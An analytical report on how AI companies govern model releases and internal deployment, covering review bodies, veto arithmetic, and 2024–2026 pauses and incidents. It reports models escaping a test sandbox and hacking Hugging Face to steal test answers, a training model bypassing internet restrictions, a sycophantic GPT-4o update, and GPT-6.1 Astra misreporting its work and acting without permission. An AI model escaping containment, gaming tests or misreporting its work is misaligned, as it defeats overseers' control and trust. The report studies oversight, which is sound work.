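Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If only its staff use a model, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

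Internal deployment can therefore come first. The next Risk Report must explain how the company decided on any such deployment that would otherwise have gone without review, and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since. This review cannot stop the deployment it examines, but it may make executives more careful, because they know they will have to defend the decision to colleagues, directors and the public.

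#### Marginal risk arguments

The board and the Trust have to approve a Risk Report only when a marginal risk argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. For example, if Anthropic found that a new model would give attackers dangerous help, but argued that a rival's model already gave them the same help, the chief executive and the officer could not approve the report alone.

This argument should be treated differently because competing companies could each point to the others, and all could release dangerous models without any accepting responsibility for the total risk. Directors and trustees further from the competition may be better placed to resist it.

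The rule's weakness is that the people it restrains also judge whether it applies. If the executives describe the risk as low in absolute terms, they do not need a marginal risk argument or the extra approval it requires. The board and the Trust still receive the report and could challenge that description, but only after the executives have decided.

OpenAI may relax its safeguards, without a separate vote, if it confirms that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must also find that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are more specific than Anthropic's rule, but OpenAI's leaders decide whether the company has met them.

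The companies also differ on who can change the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides. Executives who can change a rule can avoid its limits without breaking it, and both companies have loosened their rules.

#### What Anthropic's staff can see and report

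At least 200 employees must receive the final, unredacted Risk Report, and all staff with regular clearance must receive a version with few redactions. This makes it harder for executives to misdescribe a test result, because some readers may have run the test.

Employees can report suspected violations of the policy anonymously or by name. They can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, employees must also be able to send it to a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and the company must promptly tell it about any confirmed violation that creates a material safety risk.

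Anthropic promises protection from retaliation to people who make reports. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

These procedures help employees who think the company has broken its own rules. They are less useful to an employee who thinks the chief executive and the officer followed every step but still made a bad decision. That employee can criticise the draft, and the criticism will reach the board, but there is no formal way to appeal.

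### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Four other large developers published frameworks in 2025 that describe the decision more briefly. At Google DeepMind, a model that has reached a critical capability level needs a safety case, and a corporate governance body must judge that case adequate before general release. The people who make that judgment work for Google. This requirement would not have applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro if its test results stayed below the alert threshold, as the experimental version's did.

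At Meta, a leadership team reviews the risk assessment and can approve the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. At Microsoft, the executives in charge of the AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision after receiving the test results and a recommendation. xAI's framework relies on "risk owners", staff who are each responsible for a particular risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough detail to compare their rules more closely.

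| Decision | Who reviews | Who decides | Who can block | Who learns of an override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release at OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designate | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The committee, if it asks or executives tell it; staff who request a summary |
| Frontier reinforcement learning at OpenAI (guidelines) | Senior research and safety leaders | The same leaders | Any one of them | Not applicable, since each reviewer has a veto |
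| Risk Report at Anthropic | Internal experts and colleagues | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Presumably either of the two | The board, the Trust and, through the report, at least 200 staff |
| Risk Report at Anthropic that depends on a marginal risk argument | Internal experts and colleagues | The same two, with the board and the Trust | The board or the Trust as well | The board and the Trust, before the decision takes effect |

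### How much a veto is worth

A simple model with invented numbers shows why these differences matter. Suppose three reviewers examine every proposed release, and each recognises an unsafe one 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss 6.4% of unsafe releases (0.4³). If they always make the same mistakes, the second and third reviewers add nothing, and 40% of unsafe releases get past them.

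Reviewers also object to some safe releases. Suppose three independent reviewers each object to 10% of them. If any one reviewer can veto a release, together they will block 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of the safe ones.

If the review is advisory and executives override half of the objections regardless of merit, about 53% of unsafe releases go ahead. That total is the 6.4% that nobody noticed plus half of the other 93.6%.

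| Rule | Unsafe releases that go ahead | Safe releases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer with a veto | 40% | 10% |
| Three independent reviewers, each with a veto | 6.4% | 27% |
| Three reviewers who think alike, each with a veto | 40% | 10% |
| Three independent reviewers, two of whom must object | 35% | 2.8% |
| Three independent reviewers whose advice executives override half the time | 53% | 14% |

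In this example, one reviewer with a veto stops more unsafe releases than three independent reviewers who can only advise. A company that hires more reviewers but makes their review advisory could therefore become less safe. Requiring two of the three to object avoids most false alarms, but it lets through more than five times as many unsafe releases as letting any one of them veto.

Whether single vetoes do more good than harm depends on how common and how harmful unsafe releases are. Suppose 10 out of 100 proposed releases are unsafe. With single vetoes, the reviewers block about 9 of those 10, but they also block 24 of the 90 safe ones. More than two thirds of the blocked releases are therefore safe, and executives would soon notice. The company might then take the vetoes away even if they were working as intended.

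Single vetoes stop about 4.7 more unsafe releases per 100 proposals than the advisory rule does, but they also block about 12.2 more safe ones. They are the better choice if an unsafe release does more than 2.6 times as much damage as holding back a safe one. For a model that could contribute to a catastrophe, the damage could be thousands of times greater. Blocking a release also often only delays it, because the developer can gather more evidence or improve the safeguards and try again. The advisory rule may be good enough for a model whose worst likely failure is an annoying product.

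The model understates the case for advisory review by assuming that executives override objections at random. A good executive would override mistaken objections more often than correct ones. If the executive overrode 80% of mistaken objections but only 20% of correct ones, about 25% of unsafe releases would go ahead and only 5% of safe ones would be blocked. This is the best argument for letting someone weigh the reviewers' advice. But the executive would have to be very good at telling correct objections from mistaken ones, often on a subject the reviewers know better. Commercial pressure also makes good judgment harder, because the releases that executives most want to save may be the most capable and therefore the most dangerous.

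Real reviewers' judgments partly overlap. The leaders who review a training run at OpenAI all read the same safety case, so an omission could mislead them all. If the three reviewers in the example think alike in half of all cases and independently in the rest, they miss about 23% of unsafe releases. A company can reduce this overlap by choosing people with different expertise and having them form their views separately, as the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case did.

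Reviewers must also be willing to use a veto. Suppose career worries keep each of the three independent reviewers silent about half of their concerns, whether those concerns are right or mistaken. Each reviewer would then stop only 30% of unsafe releases. Together they would miss about 34% (0.7³), more than five times as many as if they always spoke up.

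## Releases that were stopped, delayed or allowed

Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed several models and went ahead with others despite warnings. A company that pauses a model usually presents the pause as its safety process at work. But executives sometimes pause for reasons of their own, and sometimes an accident leaves them little choice. Three questions help to tell these cases apart:

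- Did the objection come before the decision? A warning that arrives afterwards cannot have caused it.
- Did someone with power want the opposite? If everyone agreed, the case says little about what happens when they don't.
- Did the company bear a cost? Executives can easily accept advice that costs them nothing.

If a company stopped a release and the answer to all three is yes, its reviewers probably restrained it.

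### Two releases of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, five months after it first published its Preparedness Framework. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risk into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. Staff received invitations to a launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

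The safety staff complained that they had too little time for testing. They had not found a danger that executives then ignored, and OpenAI rated the model as medium risk, which its framework allowed it to release. More testing might not have changed that rating, but a week of tests provides weaker evidence than a month, and the people who set the release date limited how much evidence the reviewers could collect.

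In April 2025, before OpenAI updated GPT-4o, some of its expert testers said that the new version felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, and a trial with a small share of users suggested that people liked it. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its launch checks had included no test for flattery and that releasing the update had been the wrong decision.

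The testers had only an impression to set against the managers' figures. The most persuasive figure showed that users liked the update, but flattery would improve that result. OpenAI later promised to treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch even when the evidence was a matter of judgment. The public knows about the testers' doubts because the update failed in front of millions of people and OpenAI had to explain why.

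### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Only approved organisations could use it, to find and fix flaws in their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, gave some support to Anthropic's reason for caution. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

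It is harder to check how much Anthropic lost by delaying Mythos. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote on X in October that the company had held the model back from February to June. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei thought Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The claim is plausible because four months is a long time in this market, but the size of the lead is Anthropic's own estimate.

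No public account describes an executive who wanted a general release and lost the argument. The restriction looks like a choice that Anthropic's leaders made after seeing the test results. It shows that they would accept a commercial cost, but not whether the company's reviewers could have imposed one. The restriction was also imperfect, since Tech Trenches notes that an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

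### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack when run without their usual guardrails. It had just released one, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable unreleased model. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape the test environment, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services. Hugging Face had detected an intrusion a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

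A release review could not have prevented this. OpenAI was not yet proposing to release the stronger model, and its review of Sol presumably covered the version that customers use. OpenAI concluded from later tests that its production safeguards would have stopped the attack. If so, the company could have judged the product correctly and still been in danger from the same model running without those safeguards in its own test environment.

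The two employees' emails about poor monitoring reached senior executives months before the breach, but the executives prioritized the release schedule. This is the clearest recorded example of decision-makers overriding an internal warning. The warning was about how OpenAI tested its models, which no formal release review covered.

Critics also thought that OpenAI should have halted work on the models under its framework. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quoted several who believed that the attack met the framework's definition of Critical hacking ability, the level that requires a halt. OpenAI did not directly say whether the attack had reached that level, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee.

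The definition of Critical can be read as either including or excluding the models. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can develop working attacks "of all severity levels" against many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought the models met the definition on a plain reading, but conceded that the flaws the models exploited might not have been severe enough to meet the first condition. OpenAI continued to rate Sol as High, the level below Critical.

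A similar dispute had followed the release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. Critics said the company had skipped the protections against misaligned behaviour that this rating required. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this model had not demonstrated that ability. Johnson pointed out in July that the models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly worked alone for days. When executives also interpret the rule, a release can go ahead even if reviewers find what the rule describes.

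### The training pauses of August and September

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any task that let them execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

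This is strong evidence that the attack caused the pause, since the employees' warnings had not led to one. OpenAI said the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring a model added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it. A company might exaggerate such a figure to look responsible, but the expense is believable because the work included rebuilding the systems its researchers used every day.

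*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause in training. Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests, which the company discovered by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. Anthropic's claim could be right without the company having stopped training, but its record gave no reason to be confident in that claim.

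OpenAI's second pause followed a smaller escape. On 20 September, a model in training was using a stored copy of the web to search for information about the writer of a blog post. When its searches failed, it found that the system for looking up internet addresses could still reach the internet, and it used this route to send questions to a public chatbot. After a test question about the capital of France worked, it sent 18 more, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

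OpenAI had written a safety case for this work. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. OpenAI stopped the run and abandoned that model's training. It then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models while it closed the gap and red-teamed its defences again. IT之家 reported that the pause lasted 11 days.

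An incident forced this pause too, but the safety case changed how OpenAI responded. Because the company had written down the assumptions it was relying on, staff could see that the failure undermined more than one run. In September OpenAI stopped nearly everything that depended on the broken assumption, whereas in August it had stopped some work and then sorted through it task by task.

OpenAI also responded too slowly. The run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether they should stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a person had acknowledged the alert, although OpenAI's own rule allowed only 30 minutes. The company has since built a control system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but a person still has to give the order.

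Nearly all of this information comes from OpenAI. Hugging Face could confirm that someone had broken into its systems, but no outsider could see which training runs stopped or when they resumed.

### GPT-6 Astra

While OpenAI was still dealing with the July breach, its testers found that GPT-6 Astra, a model not involved in the breach, was unusually good at hacking. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced a pause on any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

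Astra is the best example of a published rule delaying a release. Testers found the danger before release, OpenAI treated its uncertainty as a reason for caution, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the framework required the slowdown. The breach makes the rule's effect harder to isolate, because OpenAI was already tightening security across its research and might have slowed Astra anyway. OpenAI had also set no public launch date, so outsiders cannot measure how long the delay was.

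On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and had found two previously unknown flaws during another test. Working with experts, it had also built an attack that took control of a computer when the user opened a file in a protected browser. OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model, which it did that month. At first, only a small group of testers had access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

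OpenAI published part of its evidence. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for Sol. Filters and monitors would have to catch the requests Astra didn't refuse. OpenAI also recreated the July conditions by giving models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, and Astra attempted none.

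The second result is encouraging, but OpenAI had designed the test around a failure it already understood. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that, in a different test, the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised simulated attacks on software that other people would install. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. Both test results can be true, since a model may respect explicit restrictions better and still overstep when nobody has stated one.

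The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model with sufficient safeguards, so the company did not break its rule. The company's leaders were responsible for judging whether the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI expected its monitors to mistakenly interrupt some harmless work by legitimate users.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The model had misreported its work, acted without permission and tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, but it was less likely than earlier models to give up on hard tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described "a trade off" between keeping a model to what it is authorised to do and avoiding laziness, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

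This case comes closest to a release stopped by review. OpenAI's own researchers objected before the release, and the company had a date in mind for it. No incident involving this model forced the decision, but OpenAI announced it eight days after the September escape, when another failure would have been especially embarrassing.

The researchers faced no evident opposition from anyone powerful. OpenAI did not name the person who made the decision. The model's faults also made it a worse product, so the executives responsible for sales had reason to agree with the researchers.

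Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was a moderate setback for OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November. That was between two and a half and seven weeks later than planned, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company expected to use the withheld model as the basis for further training, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). It also had another model to sell, the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, which it released at its developer conference, as Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* noted.

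OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra only from the public. Jain said that the company wanted development to be safe everywhere but set an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reported that OpenAI did not say whether its staff would keep testing the model. It also noted that most of the year's incidents had happened during internal evaluation, where the bar was apparently lower.

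The replacement did not fully solve the problem either. The GPT-6.2 system card, quoted by thezvi, described the released models as more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. Jain gave no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders cannot tell how much better a model had to be to meet the standard for release.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no security or safety problem had prompted the delay and that the company would use the time to protect its models against theft and improve their alignment. Anthropic had also put off the general release of some new models until its filters against misuse improved, and it described the delays as costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing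 the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Here the chief executive made the decision, and no one is known to have opposed it. It therefore remains unclear whether a chief executive could refuse a similar delay if a reviewer wanted one. The postponed releases may be closer to a stop caused by review, since they depend on whether the filters meet a standard, but Anthropic also sets that standard.

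The delay affected work inside Anthropic. The company was moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The delay may set back the model's arrival by much less than six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

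Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or could see when training began. The post also noted that on 26 October the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, as a risk to investors. The delay probably happened, since a company can face legal penalties for a false statement in such a document. But Anthropic first presented it as a warning about lost revenue and later as evidence of responsibility.

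Tech Trenches added that the share price rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but acknowledged that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay. A better reason not to overestimate the cost is that Anthropic had released its two newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three weeks earlier. The company delayed future income while its current products kept selling.

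Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes does not. Both accounts fit the evidence, but neither includes a figure for how often Anthropic made such sacrifices.

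### What caused each decision

| Decision | Did an objection come first? | Did someone with power want to go ahead? | Cost of stopping | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o released, May 2024 | Yes, about the time for tests | Yes | None, as it launched on time | The launch date prevailed |
| GPT-4o update released, April 2025 | Yes, from some testers | Yes | None until the withdrawal | Managers trusted the favourable figures |
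| Mythos Preview restricted, April 2026 | Yes, from test results | Unknown | Part of a lead, by Amodei's estimate | Leaders' choice after testing |
| Tests continued before the Hugging Face breach | Yes, from two employees | Yes | None, as testing continued | Executives overrode a warning |
| OpenAI training pause, August 2026 | Yes, but it had not led to a pause | Unknown after the breach | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Incident |
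| GPT-6 Astra delayed, then released | Yes, from test results | Unknown | Delay of unknown length | Framework rule, alongside the breach |
| OpenAI training pause, September 2026 | No public sign of one | Unknown | 11 days and one abandoned model | Incident that broke a safety case |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, September 2026 | Yes, from researchers | Unknown | A missed October launch | Review that leaders accepted |
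| Anthropic training delay, November 2026 | No specific one known | No public sign of it | At least six weeks | Leaders' choice |

There is no public evidence in any of these cases that reviewers stopped something a powerful executive still wanted to do. In the three cases where people with power clearly wanted to go ahead, they did. The two delays that OpenAI's board committee requested may be exceptions, but its chair said the committee met no resistance, which suggests that the executives did not strongly disagree.

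Review has had some effect. OpenAI's leaders acted on information from reviewers in their decisions about both Astra models, and reviewers do not need a veto when leaders accept good advice. But the record is much better evidence that reviewers can persuade leaders than that they can overrule them.

### Decisions the public does not see

Companies have good reason to announce that they held back a model and little reason to announce that they overrode an objection. The public record may therefore contain far more restraint than the decisions themselves did. If a company acts on a share r of serious objections, makes a share a of those decisions public, and a share b of its overridden objections also becomes public, the share of restraint in the public record is:

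ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

Suppose hypothetically that reviewers raise 200 serious objections over several years and executives act on half of them. The company publicises 60% of the cases in which it held back, and 5% of the overridden objections leak. The public then hears of 60 cases of restraint and five overrides, so the company seems to listen 92% of the time. If executives had acted on only 20 of the objections, the public would hear of 12 cases of restraint and nine overrides. The company would seem to listen 57% of the time, although it had acted on only 10% of the objections.

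How these cases became public fits this pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their own pauses. The press reported the complaints about GPT-4o's tests and the employees' emails about monitoring. The doubts about the 2025 update emerged after it had failed publicly. According to KTVU, Google disclosed in September 2026, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had hacked three companies in May.

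Companies also choose when to disclose problems. The news outlet Transformer calculated that OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose that an unreleased model had posted its test results publicly. Two months before the disclosure, the company had celebrated the same model's work in mathematics without mentioning the problem. Researchers had improved the safeguards by the time OpenAI disclosed it, so the company could present the failure and the remedy together.

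In September, Amodei wrote of Anthropic's long risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) quotes this in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* and takes it as an admission that a report can be long without being complete.

Other biases make reviewers seem less influential than they are. Staff who leak documents are usually unhappy with a decision, and reporters are more interested in a warning that executives ignored than in one they followed. Restraint can also leave no trace, as when a team drops a risky feature early because it expects the reviewers to object. HSE believed that much of its influence on oil platforms worked this way. Because the size of these biases is unknown, the nine decisions cannot show how often reviewers get their way. A regular count of all serious objections, including the number that executives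 overrode, would be more informative than another announcement of a pause, and a company could publish it without revealing anything about its products.

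## How internal reviews are weakened, gamed or captured

Reviewers may fail to object to a dangerous model because they had too little time to find the danger, tested the wrong version, or worry about their jobs. An executive who wants to release the model then does not have to overrule them, and no one has to break a rule.

Sometimes people deliberately manipulate a review to get the answer they want, as Boeing's technical pilots did when they deceived the FAA about the 737 MAX. A review can also weaken unintentionally through a series of choices that each seem reasonable, such as skipping a slow test that found nothing last time. Those involved may not notice because they believe the review still works, as most of the people responsible for the Nimrod did. A company may also weaken a rule openly because it now thinks the rule was a mistake. Such a change needs a different response from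 manipulation, since the company has given reasons that others can examine, though critics often treat the two alike.

### Less time

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper's eight sources also said the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* noted that testers had six months for GPT-4, but some had less than a week for newer models.

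Johannes Heidecke, one of OpenAI's safety leaders at the time, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI said its tests had to keep up because it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. Experts carry out slower "deep dives", such as red teaming or laboratory studies, periodically or when the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence.

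Whether automation makes up for lost time depends on how much it speeds up the search. Suppose a team needs four weeks on average to find a certain flaw, and is equally likely to find it in each week that it looks. Its chance of finding the flaw within t weeks is 1 − e^(−t/4), which makes success almost certain in 26 weeks but only about 22% likely in one. If automation made the search ten times as fast, the chance in one week would be about 92%.

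Heidecke's answer is therefore plausible for attacks that machines carry out well. Anthropic's automated red team, for example, took a day or two to match or beat the results of bounties that had run for weeks or months. Other evidence takes longer to collect. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so those tests can no longer show that the risk is low. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end.

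The testers' complaints suggest drift under competitive pressure. They objected to the pace and the lack of resources, but did not accuse managers of hiding a known danger. An outsider can look in a model's system card for the test dates and the hours experts spent testing. If a company stops publishing these details, or if the gaps between releases shrink while the list of tests stays the same, the testers have probably lost time.

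### Narrower scope

The attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its models, a stage that its release reviews did not cover. The Preparedness Framework allowed OpenAI to review a model during development if the company's forecasts suggested a severe risk before release. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use of a model only "in some cases", when the model might get around oversight.

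This gap seems to have arisen through drift. Most of the Preparedness Framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). As late as 2025, OpenAI said that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. While models were weak, OpenAI had little reason to write rules for what they might do during a test. In August 2026 it acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities, and by November it was treating internal deployment as a stage with its own review.

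Reviewers may also test an early version of a model and never see the final one. *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, Borgmann's brief summary of the Financial Times report, says this often happened at OpenAI. Under the company's framework, a model adapted from one already rated below High ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe its abilities have grown significantly. This avoids repeating tests on nearly identical models, but reviewers test for such growth only if someone already suspects it.

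Companies can also stop checking for a kind of harm. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research, and it published its reasons. It argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that many of the remedies had to come from society as a whole. On nuclear weapons, it pointed out that much of the necessary knowledge is classified and the materials are hard to obtain.

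According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's February 2026 policy no longer covered hacking, although OpenAI and Google treated it as a core risk. Two months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The company's leaders were evidently willing to act on a danger outside the policy's main categories, but on thezvi's reading, the policy did not require them to.

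An outsider can check for a narrow scope by comparing the version named in the test results with the version on sale, and by comparing the date staff began using a model with the date of its first review. The second comparison is often impossible because companies seldom publish either date.

### Moved thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI both planned to define the next level of danger before their models reached it, and neither fully did so.

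Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, the level for models that might help people with modest skills make biological or chemical weapons. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that ASL-4 was still not fully defined.

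An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The spokesperson also denied that the company could change its rules at any time, saying that the board has to approve each change. Anthropic later added that its current policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which test whether a model is getting close to the threshold, and that these were missing.

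The revision came about seven months before Opus 4's release, so Anthropic probably did not make it to allow that release. But the company could have been more open about dropping the promise. Its main list of policy changes did not mention it, and readers could find the change only in a marked-up copy linked from the same page.

#### Anthropic's 2026 policy

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to put certain safeguards in place regardless of what its rivals did. Its new policy separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

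Anthropic gave several reasons. Telling whether a model had passed a threshold had proved much harder than it expected, and this uncertainty weakened its case for asking governments and other companies to act. Governments had moved slowly, and political priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards for higher levels by itself. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards.

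Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that they would be easy to meet, but decided that this would betray the purpose of the policy. It also defended the old policy's record, saying that the requirement to have safeguards ready before a launch had pushed staff to build better classifiers, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic hoped to keep some of that pressure by publishing safety goals and grading its own progress, though the goals are not binding.

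thezvi objected that nothing in the new policy has to happen before a release. For the most serious risks, Anthropic calls for a "strong argument" that it has guarded against them, but the company itself decides whether its argument is strong. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, saw an advantage in Risk Reports that cannot block a release, because their authors have less reason to play down what they find. Both points are convincing.

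Uncertainty about thresholds is the weakest of Anthropic's reasons. The company said it had treated doubtful cases as if the model had passed the threshold, so it already had a workable rule. A stronger reason is that the next safeguards were impossible to implement, because the old policy would then have required Anthropic to stop while its rivals continued. Critics valued the policy because it imposed that requirement. Anthropic made the change deliberately and publicly, before reaching the levels in question. The evidence does not suggest that it did so to get a particular model released, but it does show that a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment when keeping it becomes burdensome.

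#### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous AI system. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would prevent less of the total harm. It promised to remain more protective than the rival "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier position that it would not release any model posing more than a "medium" risk, and reported that experts were split. OpenAI's promise does limit what it can do, but if every careful developer adopted the same clause, the least careful developer could set the standard for the rest, who would each have to do only slightly better.

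OpenAI had written that it expected to update its 2025 framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In September 2026 it gave Astra that rating, apparently under the 2025 version. OpenAI had not promised to update the framework first, but the 2025 version did not specify safeguards for a Critical model, so the company was deciding which safeguards would be sufficient when it already had a model waiting for release.

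Outsiders can detect moved thresholds by comparing successive versions of a framework, especially if a change comes shortly before a launch. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that records changes to companies' web pages, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had reorganised its safety page and replaced the 2025 framework with newer posts among the featured resources. The edit may have been harmless, but outsiders could not check this without a dated copy.

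### Selected evidence

The people who write a safety case choose which tests to run, which results to emphasise and when to stop looking, so they can mislead a decision-maker without lying. OpenAI's managers trusted favourable figures over some testers' doubts when they released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. This was probably an honest misjudgment, since a company that knew how users would react is unlikely to have released it.

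OpenAI's framework also leaves the company much of the choice about when to seek outside evidence. The company commissions independent tests if it decides that a release warrants them, and the Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to ask independent experts for an opinion. A company that seeks outside opinions only when it is already worried will miss dangers it has not thought of.

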